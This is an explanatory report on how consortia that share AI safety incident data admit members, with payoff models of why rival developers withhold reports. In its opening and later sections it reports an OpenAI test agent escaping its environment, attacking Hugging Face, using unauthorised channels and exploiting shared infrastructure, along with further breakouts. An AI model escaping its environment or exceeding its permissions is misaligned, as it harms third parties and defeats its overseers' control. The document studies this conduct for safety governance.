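# Membership and Admission Rules for Industry Consortia That Share AI Safety Incident Data

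## AI incident data and the bodies that pool it

Some companies that build advanced AI systems confidentially share information about flaws in those systems, attacks on them and dangerous abilities they find in them. They do this through private bodies with restricted membership, and several groups have proposed new bodies for similar purposes. Whether such a body works depends heavily on which firms it admits, what it asks them to contribute, whether anyone checks their contributions, and how it deals with members that cheat.

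In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers with little human direction, when the agent broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Rival developers, who test agents too, would want a prompt account of how the agent got out, what task it was pursuing, which alarms failed to go off and what traces it left in the logs. They could then fix the same weakness in their own systems and search their records for the same traces. Such a search might well have found something. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other AI firms later disclosed a series of further breakouts, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

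An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, caused harm or broke a limit set on the system. The breakout would count even if Hugging Face had suffered no damage, because the agent left an environment it had no permission to leave. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. If a firewall had blocked the same agent from leaving, OpenAI would have had a near miss, and others could have learned much the same from it.

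A *consortium* is a private body whose members exchange information under agreed rules. Such bodies have two recurring problems, free riders and adverse selection. A *free rider* is a member that receives the others' information and contributes little or none. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of a body with weak rules to attract the firms that most need its good reputation. A developer that has recently had an embarrassing breakout has more to gain from belonging to a safety body than a developer with a clean record, so it has good reason to join if membership requires only a signature.

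### Sharing, reporting and response

One AI breakout can set off three separate flows of information, which people often confuse. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the clearest attempt to distinguish them. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry non-profit through which the largest US developers already exchange safety information.

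*Incident response* comes first and involves containing the event and recovering from it, under pressure and with incomplete facts. The developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it, sometimes with outside forensic consultants or a government agency. *Incident reporting* follows, when the developer formally notifies a public authority within a set period, usually because a law or an order requires it. Information goes only from the developer to the authority. *Information sharing* is ongoing and doesn't need an incident to trigger it. Developers, researchers and governments voluntarily exchange findings in anticipation of the next problem.

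The Forum has practical reasons for the separation. A reporting law needs a threshold, and many near misses and odd signals will fall below it. If legislators lower the threshold to catch them, the authority will struggle to find the serious reports among the rest, and firms may stop volunteering early warnings. The Forum therefore assigns near misses to voluntary channels. It also warns against letting voluntary sharing expose a firm to a reporting duty, since firms would then limit what they share. A deadline that falls before anyone has found the root cause will produce an unreliable report. A duty to report also does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond.

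These arguments are plausible, but the Forum offers no data for them and has an interest in the answer, since its members are the companies that a reporting law would bind. The brief also recommends that such companies help define what they must report. If near misses are left to voluntary sharing, what the industry learns from them will depend on how willing competitors are to describe their own lapses to one another.

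The threefold scheme leaves out the possibility that a private body could require its members to report to the body itself as a condition of membership. This duty would rest on contract, not law, and the body could impose only the sanctions its members had agreed to. The Frontier Model Forum has not presented its own channel that way. It calls the arrangement voluntary, and in slides for a government workshop two days after the brief, it added that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

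### Why membership matters

A developer can share information about a flaw and still use it. When one developer explains to five others how a jailbreak works (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), all six can defend against it. Many flaws affect more than one company. Yet Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) complain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that people who find flaws affecting everyone report them to only one company. They built FLARE-AI, an open system that lets anyone file a single report and routes it to every party that needs to see it. At its release in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive the reports.

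A consortium instead restricts its incident data to members. This makes the data a club good, the economists' term for something that many can use at once but that its owners can keep others from using. A working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so the group has to stay small enough to trust. Access is also the main thing a consortium can offer or withhold, and if everyone could read the reports, nobody would need to contribute in order to see them.

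Each new member brings knowledge but might also leak what others report. To illustrate how this balance changes as a body grows, suppose that each member has a 10% chance of discovering a given flaw within a year, and that each company receiving the report has a 2% chance of leaking it. Both figures are invented. If the members act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* members finds the flaw is 1 − 0.9^*n*, and the chance that at least one of the other *n* − 1 leaks the report is 1 − 0.98^(*n* − 1). A seventh member raises the chance of discovery from 47% to 52%, and the chance of a leak from 9.6% to 11.4%. A twenty-first member adds only 1.2 percentage points to the chance of discovery and 1.4 to the chance of a leak.

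Whether the twenty-first member is still worth admitting depends on how much harm a leak does compared with a missed flaw, and at least as much on which firm the member is. The formula treats all firms alike, but real firms differ greatly in how careful their security is and in whether their models fail in ways nobody else has seen. An admission rule is meant to distinguish applicants on these grounds.

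### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. The announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes about a year of preparation, in which the members' experts and lawyers settled the scope and the legal protections. In earlier trial runs, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had observed.

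The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, which undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in what a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who the attackers are, how they get in and what technical signs they leave.
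- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's acting autonomously.

The published categories cover kinds of knowledge (a flaw, an adversary, an ability) rather than incidents, which are one of several ways to acquire that knowledge. A developer whose agent had escaped from a test could share what the escape revealed about the model's autonomy without disclosing the escape. The published categories do not address this, though the full agreement may.

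The Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year in February 2026. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts in biology and computer security that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. Its May brief credited the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but gave no examples or figures.

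The most specific account of the channel in use is a Bloomberg story that Hindustan Times carried in April 2026 as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. It reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more advanced one, against the owner's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part; Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The case shows that rivals will pool information against a common opponent. It is weaker evidence that they will share data about their own incidents, because a company that reports somebody else's copying admits no failure of its own, and stopping the copying protects its revenue as well as public safety.

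So far, only the six members take part in the exchange. In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it would pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it still described that expansion as work in progress. The legal form allows for this expansion. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that all members are party to a voluntary "side agreement" on information sharing (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Joining the exchange is therefore separate from joining the Forum, at least on paper, and a company might one day join only the exchange. The Forum has published its criteria for full membership but not what it would ask of such a company.

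Much else about the arrangement is not public either. The Frontier Model Forum's overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists the three categories and points to the announcement, the progress update and the May brief. The brief adds a list of nine permitted uses for shared information, all tied to safety and security. None of these four documents includes the text of the agreement, the number of items shared or the number of members that shared them. They also don't mention a minimum contribution, a deadline, a check on accuracy or a penalty. The good reasons for keeping jailbreaks secret hardly apply to the rules under which members exchange them. An outsider cannot tell whether six companies contribute or two, and a firm considering joining the pilot would have to ask the Forum for these details.

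### The planned AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. Existing ISACs let companies within a sector, such as finance, water or healthcare, exchange warnings about threats, mostly to their computer systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the AI-ISAC jointly to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's national cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

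Progress since then has been slow. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that the plan for the center was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were weighing several options, wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private bodies, and had not decided how to balance government and industry leadership. No later official statement on the center has been found, and there is no sign that it had opened by early December 2026. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviews the Action Plan's 103 recommendations as of late August. It could not publicly verify progress on 33 of them and does not discuss the AI-ISAC.

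Federal officials may have turned their attention elsewhere. CNA reports that in November the president's new AI task force discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force.

Some of those who already run sharing bodies doubt that the country needs another. The IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's center, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that AI is one attack tool among many, that nobody has built an ISAC for phishing, and that nothing prevents the government from sending AI threat intelligence through existing centers. Meserole likewise urged Congress to build on existing channels, which he thought would be faster and more effective than starting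 new institutions. Both speak for bodies that a new center might compete with, but their point about duplication has some merit, especially where attackers use AI as a weapon. It is weaker where the AI system itself fails. An agent that leaves its test environment is not an attack tactic, and a bank's security team has little use for most of the detail that another AI developer would want.

Two other bodies are easy to confuse with the planned center. The first is a private group at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida that launched under the same name in October 2025 (AI-ISAC press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025). The second is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House set up in July 2026. CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury,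 Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Gold Eagle is already operating, and companies that volunteer to take part help confirm and repair flaws that AI models have found in ordinary software (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). The clearinghouse's purpose does not include handling failures of the AI models themselves.

### Two private proposals from 2026

In August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and turn them into practical guidance (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, which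 they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is reportedly modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

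## Why competing firms withhold incident reports

SAFE, like any consortium for incident data, would depend on developers telling competitors about their own failures. The reporting developer bears nearly all the burden, while most of the benefit goes to the companies that read the report. Economists began to study this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging firms to exchange information about computer break-ins. Their predictions of how much firms will share differ, largely because they make different assumptions about how one firm's security affects another's sales.

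### What a report costs and what it earns

People harmed by an incident may ask a court to let them see the company's report, which is a written account of the failure by the party best placed to describe it. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the breach at Hugging Face, according to a headline in Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. A regulator that obtains a report may open an investigation. The report may also alarm customers and investors. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites evidence that some security breaches caused statistically significant falls in the market value of the affected firms.

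A report can also help rivals. Their sales staff might mention the failure to customers, and their engineers might learn something about how the model was built. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the secrets of designing and training a model often fit into a few sentences. An honest account of why an agent broke out might have to reveal one of those secrets, such as which behaviour its training had rewarded. Toner also argued that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for keeping information about risks from governments and the public, since the most valuable information, such as the results of capability tests, overlaps little with trade secrets. That argument is weaker for a consortium, where reports go to the companies best able to exploit technical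 details.

The harm from reporting an incident includes only what the developer would have avoided by staying silent. If a victim or journalist is going to make the incident public, the developer will face a lawsuit and worried customers whatever it tells the consortium. But if only a dozen employees know about the incident, a report could lead to all of that harm.

Reporting can also benefit the firm that reports. Other members may recognise the fault and supply a fix. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add that reporting a breach can show customers that a firm takes security seriously, and they cite earlier work suggesting that firms which share information deter hackers. Access to other members' reports is usually the main reason to join, but a member gets that access whether or not it reports its own incidents. It gives a member a reason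 to report only if the consortium has a *reciprocity rule*, which makes what a member receives depend on what it contributes.

### Withholding and misuse

*Withholding* means failing to report an event that the rules require a member to report. *Misuse* means leaking other members' data or using it for a purpose the rules forbid, such as winning a rival's customers. The Frontier Model Forum describes its own arrangement as purely voluntary. A member that reports nothing under such an arrangement may be a free rider, but it is not withholding, because no rule requires it to report.

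Firms withhold incident reports partly because they fear the information will be misused. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 a security firm, Next Generation Software Services, cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre. The firm complained that CERT had told third parties, including potential competitors, about the vulnerabilities it reported. A consortium can reduce this fear by circulating less detail or removing the reporter's name, but either change makes it harder for other members to notice that a report is incomplete.

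### A model of the decision to report

Suppose a consortium has *n* = 6 members and each has one incident to report in every round, where a round might last three months. For each report, the member that files it loses *c* = 6 and each of the other members gains *b* = 2. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

Each report leaves the member that files it 6 worse off and the other five 10 better off between them, so the group gains. If everyone reports, each member receives 10, loses 6 and comes out 4 ahead. But in a single round, a member that withholds its report avoids the loss of 6 and still receives any benefit from the others' reports, so it is better off by 6 whatever they do. If all six reason this way, they all withhold and gain nothing.

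Members that expect to meet again have more to lose, because the consortium can expel anyone it catches. Three more quantities then matter:

- *B* = (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* is what a member gains per round while everyone reports. In the example it is 4.
- *d*, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. It is below 1 because firms are impatient and because the consortium may not last. Let it be 0.8.
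- *p* is the probability that the consortium detects a withheld report before the next round.

A member in good standing can look forward to *B* in every later round. The present value of that stream is *dB* + *d*²*B* + *d*³*B* and so on, which adds up to *dB*/(1 − *d*), or 16 in the example. Withholding saves *c* now but gives the member a probability *p* of losing the whole stream. Reporting is stable if

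*c* ≤ *p* · *dB*/(1 − *d*).

Here that means 6 ≤ 16*p*, so *p* must be at least 0.375. The consortium has to catch at least three in every eight withheld reports.

Each member can be less vigilant than that. If each of the other five has an independent 9% chance of noticing signs of a withheld incident, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.91^5, or about 37.6%. This is just enough, provided that whoever notices tells the consortium and the consortium acts on one member's evidence. The consortium can also raise *p* by checking reports itself.

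Some incidents cost far more to report than others. Suppose a member expects its later reports to cost the usual 6 but now faces one that would reveal something very damaging. It will withhold that report if the cost exceeds 16*p*, which is 8 when *p* is 0.5. Even if detection is certain, it will withhold a report that costs more than 16, because expulsion is the worst penalty the consortium can impose. Members will therefore withhold the most costly reports first, and these will often be about the worst incidents. A consortium could receive a steady flow of minor reports and appear to be working well while missing the most important ones.

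If every report cost more, cooperation would collapse sooner, because higher costs also reduce the value of membership. Once the ordinary report costs more than 8, reporting is unstable at any level of detection.

The required level of detection also depends on the other assumptions. Each row of this table after the first changes one of them and keeps the rest the same.

| Case | Net cost of a report | Value of remaining a member | Lowest *p* at which reporting is stable |
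|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 | 16 | 0.375 |
| A seventh member joins | 6 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Each member has an incident in only half the rounds | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Members care less about the future (*d* = 0.6) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Each rival's accident would cost the author 0.4 | 4 | 24 | 0.17 |
| Each rival's accident would earn the author 0.4 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The row on less frequent incidents points to a problem for a consortium that wants to handle only rare and serious events. Its members would receive few reports, so they would lose little by being expelled. Including near misses would help, because they happen more often and are probably less damaging to report. The row on impatience may also matter for AI developers. A company that expects the next two years to decide who wins the market will give little weight to what it might learn from a consortium in year five.

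The model leaves out several things that would make reporting harder to sustain. It assumes that the consortium never expels an innocent member and would expel a guilty one, even a large developer whose reports everybody wants. It also assumes that an expelled firm learns nothing more from the others. If the firm could read the same findings in a published paper a month later, or hire someone who had seen them, it would lose much less than 16 by being expelled.

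### When a rival's accident also hurts the firm

The last two rows of the table depend on how much a rival's accident harms the firm that could have prevented it. If a rival's agent caused a disaster, legislators might restrict every developer and customers might come to distrust them all. Suppose each warned rival avoids an accident that would have cost the reporting firm 0.4. With five rivals, the firm recovers 2 of the 6 that the report costs, and the consortium needs to catch only one withheld report in six. At 1.2 per rival, the firm recovers the full cost, so reporting is worthwhile even in a single round with no penalty.

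A rival's accident can also benefit the reporting firm, if customers who leave the rival tend to switch to that firm. A warning that helps the rival avoid an accident then reduces the reporting firm's future sales. If the benefit is 0.4 per rival, the net cost of a report rises to 8, and reporting is stable only if detection is certain.

Both effects probably exist in the AI industry, and their balance is likely to depend on the size of the accident. A moderately embarrassing failure sends customers to a competitor, while a catastrophe could bring restrictions on every developer. Developers would therefore have the most reason to warn one another about the gravest dangers, but a report of a narrowly avoided catastrophe is also one of the most damaging to the firm that makes it. The model does not determine which consideration is stronger, and the answer may differ between a market leader,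 which has the most to lose from new restrictions, and a challenger hoping to take its customers.

### What the economic literature adds

Gordon and colleagues set these effects aside. In their model, two firms neither gain nor lose from each other's break-ins and pay nothing to share, yet they still don't share freely.

In the model, each firm spends money on security, and when it shares what it has learned, part of that spending also protects the other firm. In the simplest version, information from the partner replaces some of a firm's own spending. Suppose, to put invented numbers into the formulas, that each firm would spend 10 on its own and that each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends about 6.7 and receives the equivalent of another 3.3 from its partner, so it gets the same protection for two thirds of the price. If one firm stops sharing, its partner has to go back to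 spending 10. The partner still shares half of what it learns, so the firm that stopped receives the equivalent of 5 and needs to spend only 5 itself. It has lowered its own costs by making its partner spend more.

Gordon and colleagues prove that when two firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. This result is more pessimistic than that of the one-round model above, where withholding spares a firm the burden of reporting. Even if a consortium removed all legal and reputational harm from reporting, firms could still have a reason to withhold.

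They also find that a body which could enforce sharing at no cost would always reduce its members' total costs, counting both security spending and expected losses, but would not always make them safer. In one of their numerical examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more on security than its expected losses increase. This calculation excludes harm to anyone outside the group, and with AI incidents outsiders might suffer most of the harm. A developer that relied on its competitors' test results and reduced its own testing could save money while putting the public at greater risk.

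They propose charging each member for the losses that the other members suffer, less a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would be if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Each firm would then bear the consequences of withholding information, and if every firm shared fully and spent the right amount, the charges and subsidies would cancel out. But the body would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affected its risk. This would be difficult even for computer break-ins, and if an AI agent escaped but did no damage, it is hard to see what loss the body would charge for.

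Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 magazine survey as evidence of the problem. It asked companies whom they notified after a security incident. About 48% of respondents said nobody, and fewer than 10% notified an ISAC. The survey is old, and its figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the companies belonged to an ISAC, but they fit the prediction.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model that includes customers. In it, two competing firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing is risky because news of a breach may leak and drive customers away. But when one firm shares, customers become more confident in the other firm's security, so the other firm can raise its price. The firm that shared can then raise its own price with less fear of being undercut. This benefit is greatest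 when the products are close substitutes, so firms share more in more competitive markets. Larger firms also share more because they gain on more sales.

This conclusion depends on customers noticing and rewarding what firms learn from each other. If a competitor's sharing reduced demand for a firm's product instead of raising it, the only symmetric equilibrium in the model would again be no sharing. It is unclear whether buyers of AI services pay that much attention to a developer's membership of a safety body. Firms in the model never share everything, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that leaks become too costly before firms reach that point. Firms also benefit partly because their customers pay higher prices, which a competition authority might not welcome.

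Neither model allows a firm to lie. Ziv (1993), whose work Gordon and colleagues summarise, studied lying in trade associations whose members exchange figures on their own production costs. A member has reason to understate its costs, because rivals that think it is efficient will produce less and leave it more of the market. Members share truthfully only if the association charges them for reports, with higher charges for reporting lower costs. The association can pay this money to the other members.

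To discourage members from withholding reports, an AI consortium could charge them more for declaring a quarter without incidents than for reporting several. But members might then submit trivial reports to get the lower fee. The right charge also depends on how much a firm gains by falsely declaring no incidents, which the consortium would have to guess.

### Attackers and a firm's own failures

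In practice, a developer finds it much easier to report what an outsider did to it than what it did wrong itself, but none of these models includes this distinction. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange on adversarial distillation is about as easy a case as a consortium will get, because it covers attacks by outsiders.

The benefit of pooling is large because no single company sees a whole campaign. Toner reported that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese firms. In September, a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six firms and described them as deliberately spreading their requests across several providers so that none would see enough to raise the alarm. An account that looks harmless to Google may look suspicious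 once OpenAI has described a similar one.

The reporter also benefits when its competitors block the copying, because a cheap imitation of any leading model takes customers from all of them. US officials estimate that the copying costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to the Hindustan Times story. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also describes a safety risk, that malicious actors will reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Toner cautioned that nobody outside the companies can tell how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress, but the companies' belief that it matters is enough to make them report it.

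In July 2026 OpenAI detected an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the internal record a model produces while working through a task. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users during two days of heavy activity. OpenAI stopped the campaign by July 28 and shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels. On September 30 it published an account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

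Even this report contained some bad news about OpenAI, which had to close a pathway that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. But the company published the account after disrupting the campaign, and independent researchers had also found related weaknesses at Anthropic and Google, so the admission did not single it out. In November OpenAI went further and publicly described its defences. According to its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the success rate of test attacks on hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a report also advertises the newer model, and under the payoff model, publishing it may well benefit the company.

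But even this exchange has been limited. According to the Hindustan Times story, the companies were unsure in April what antitrust law allowed them to share. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to reduce such doubts.

Developers have more reason to withhold reports of their own failures than reports of attacks. A developer that reports its own failure takes the blame itself instead of placing it on a foreign competitor, and it may lose customers to rivals. Others are also less likely to discover an unreported failure, because an attacker who targets several companies leaves traces at all of them, while a failed test may leave traces only in the logs of the company that ran it.

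OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face breakout looks like a counterexample. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. It also published a long technical account, presented the incident at the Black Hat security conference, and worked with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI's stated reason, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, is that sharing lessons with the wider community is important as AI enters a new frontier of capability.

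That may well be sincere, and the disclosure was unusually full. But the breakout had a victim outside the company, so OpenAI could hardly count on keeping it quiet and had little to gain from silence. The later breakouts that developers were slow to disclose fit the payoff model better. A better test would be whether a company promptly tells its rivals about a serious failure that stayed inside the company. If the Frontier Model Forum's members have done this, neither they nor the Forum has made it public.

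### What companies have promised and shown

Two published assessments measure how much AI companies share with one another. Both rely on public documents, so they cannot account for confidential exchanges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had signed a set of commitments first agreed in 2023. For each of 30 indicators, a company got a point if public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

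All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. Only seven earned the point for belonging to one that shares information on risks, most of them through the Frontier Model Forum. Nine showed evidence of sharing with other companies, and two, OpenAI and Anthropic, of sharing with the government. Joining a forum is easy to do and to prove, so the perfect score for membership is not much of an achievement. The evidence predates the Forum's March 2025 agreement, and a new count might be higher.

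The Forum's six members averaged 74% across all the indicators, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum began as a group of leading developers, which had more staff to write public documents and came under more pressure to publish them, so the gap doesn't show that the Forum improved its members.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how a developer will manage catastrophic risks. On sharing information with peers and governments, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less, often because they wrote that they "may" or "aim to" share information. OpenAI scored 10%, although it has since been open about distillation and the Hugging Face breakout. A company can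 evidently share more than it has promised, and Stelling and colleagues warn that it may also share less.

Companies can also weaken their promises. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately, but in the August 2025 version it says only that it may do so.

The strongest promises to share information are mostly about outside threats and model capabilities. G42 promises to share threat intelligence with industry partners. Amazon offers to share threat patterns and indicators, along with its responses to them. Anthropic would tell the Frontier Model Forum and government institutes about potential capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote on this point, none of the three companies commits to telling competitors when its own safeguards have failed.

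## Who may join

A developer deciding whether to report a failure will want to know who will read the report. A consortium largely settles this when it admits members, which is also when it knows the least about them. It can test applicants for six things, and each test will exclude some firms that would pass the others.

| What the consortium tests | What the test guards against | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
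|---|---|---|
| Capability | Members with nothing relevant to report | Evaluators, and victims of AI attacks that build no large models |
| Safety record | Firms that want the body's good name more than its data | Firms that had an incident and were honest about it |
| Ability to contribute | Free riders | Small firms with little money or few staff |
| Need for the data | Exposure of sensitive reports for no benefit | Researchers who could spot patterns but have no system to repair |
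| Trustworthiness | Leaks, misuse and sham applicants | Newcomers whom no member knows |
| Home jurisdiction | A hostile government obtaining the reports, or a breach of sanctions | Careful firms in distrusted countries |

### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three membership criteria, covering capability, safety record and willingness to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) repeats them in shorter form.

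To meet the capability criterion, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones, at scale. This limits the group to firms that face similar technical problems and can use one another's reports, but it excludes organisations that study such models or suffer attacks from them. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's breakout, would have to argue that hosting other people's models counts as deploying them. The criterion says "develop or deploy", but the page's introduction says the Forum wants members that can develop *and* deploy, a difference that matters to cloud companies.

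The safety criterion has three parts. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it assesses models throughout their life cycle, using processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

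A firm that already agrees can easily make the public acknowledgement, but one that sincerely disagrees can't, even if it has useful incidents to report. The review process takes more work to set up, but the applicant only has to show that it could stop a release, not that it ever has. Because the criteria don't cover past incidents, a firm with a recent and embarrassing breakout could meet all three parts, so the test does little against adverse selection. Still, a rule against firms with bad records might be worse, because it would exclude those with the most to teach and give every future applicant a reason to hide its failures. A better test might be how the applicant handled its last incident, including how soon it warned the people affected.

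More surprisingly, the published criteria do not cover an applicant's ability to keep other companies' secrets. The Forum may examine this privately, and the separate information-sharing agreement may cover it, but a firm could not learn from the page what security it needs.

The third criterion requires a member to commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years. This discourages firms that would join for publicity and then leave. It also makes it more likely that members will still be dealing with one another in a few years, which makes honest reporting easier to sustain in the payoff model above. But a member can meet the requirement without reporting anything.

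The fee could be high for a small applicant. The Frontier Model Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If its six members had contributed all of the 2025 revenue equally, each would have paid $500,000, or $1.5 million over three years at that rate. Amazon could easily afford that, but a non-profit evaluator might have to give up several researchers to pay it. A fee that rose with revenue would be a fairer test of commitment.

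The Forum does not state in its criteria who judges an application. Its board has one executive from each of the six member companies, so if the board decides, an applicant's competitors will judge whether its safety record is good enough.

### Advance warning of Linux flaws

The linux-distros mailing list has dealt with a similar problem for years, with almost no money. Its members make distributions, which are versions of the Linux operating system packaged with other software. They receive private warnings of security flaws, often about a week before the public learns of them, so they can prepare fixes. Anyone who joined under false pretences could exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

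*Accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* (Solar Designer, 2017), written by the list's host, gives nine criteria for membership. Two concern the type of organisation that may apply. The applicant must actively maintain a Unix-like system that makes substantial use of open-source components, and it must have users outside its own organisation. Two more concern need. The applicant must have at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. It must also not merely repackage another distribution, unless it can show that early notice would speed up its own fixes.

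The applicant must also take part in the relevant public communities and be willing to contribute work to the list, preferably on tasks the applicant names in advance. It must accept the list's secrecy policy and be able to handle encrypted e-mail. Finally, at least one of the people applying must have someone vouch for them, either a member of the private list or an unaffiliated person who has been active for years on oss-security, the public list where members later disclose the flaws.

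The need test works because it depends on what an applicant would do with a warning. In Solar Designer's example, seven days' notice might cut users' exposure from eight days to one, or from 30 days to 23, which is a much smaller proportional gain. A firm that responds slowly adds the same risk of a leak as a fast one but benefits less from each report.

One refused application shows how the tests work together. In *linux-distros membership*, Roland (2014) applied in January 2014 to join on behalf of Qlustar, a distribution for computing clusters. Qlustar took 99% of its packages unchanged from other distributions and mainly wanted early news of flaws in the kernel, the core of the system. Solar Designer replied that more kernel flaws went straight to the public list than went through the private one first, and that Qlustar had only just subscribed to the public list. Roland admitted not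 having known that the public list existed. Solar Designer was not convinced that membership would do much for Qlustar's users and asked whether anyone else was, but nobody supported the application.

That April the list admitted Amazon's version of Linux, and Roland asked for an explanation or, preferably, clear criteria. The exchange, *Request for linux-distros list membership* (Roland, 2014), includes Solar Designer's reasons. Amazon could use warnings about its whole distribution, it had many users, and its representative had a record of contributing to open-source security work that others were willing to vouch for. A web search for Qlustar had found at most one comment that might have been independent. Solar Designer believed that Qlustar was real and Roland honest, but feared that if the list accepted distributions with no visible users, somebody would invent one to get in. Roland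 called the reasoning fair and said Qlustar might apply again. The nine criteria followed three years later.

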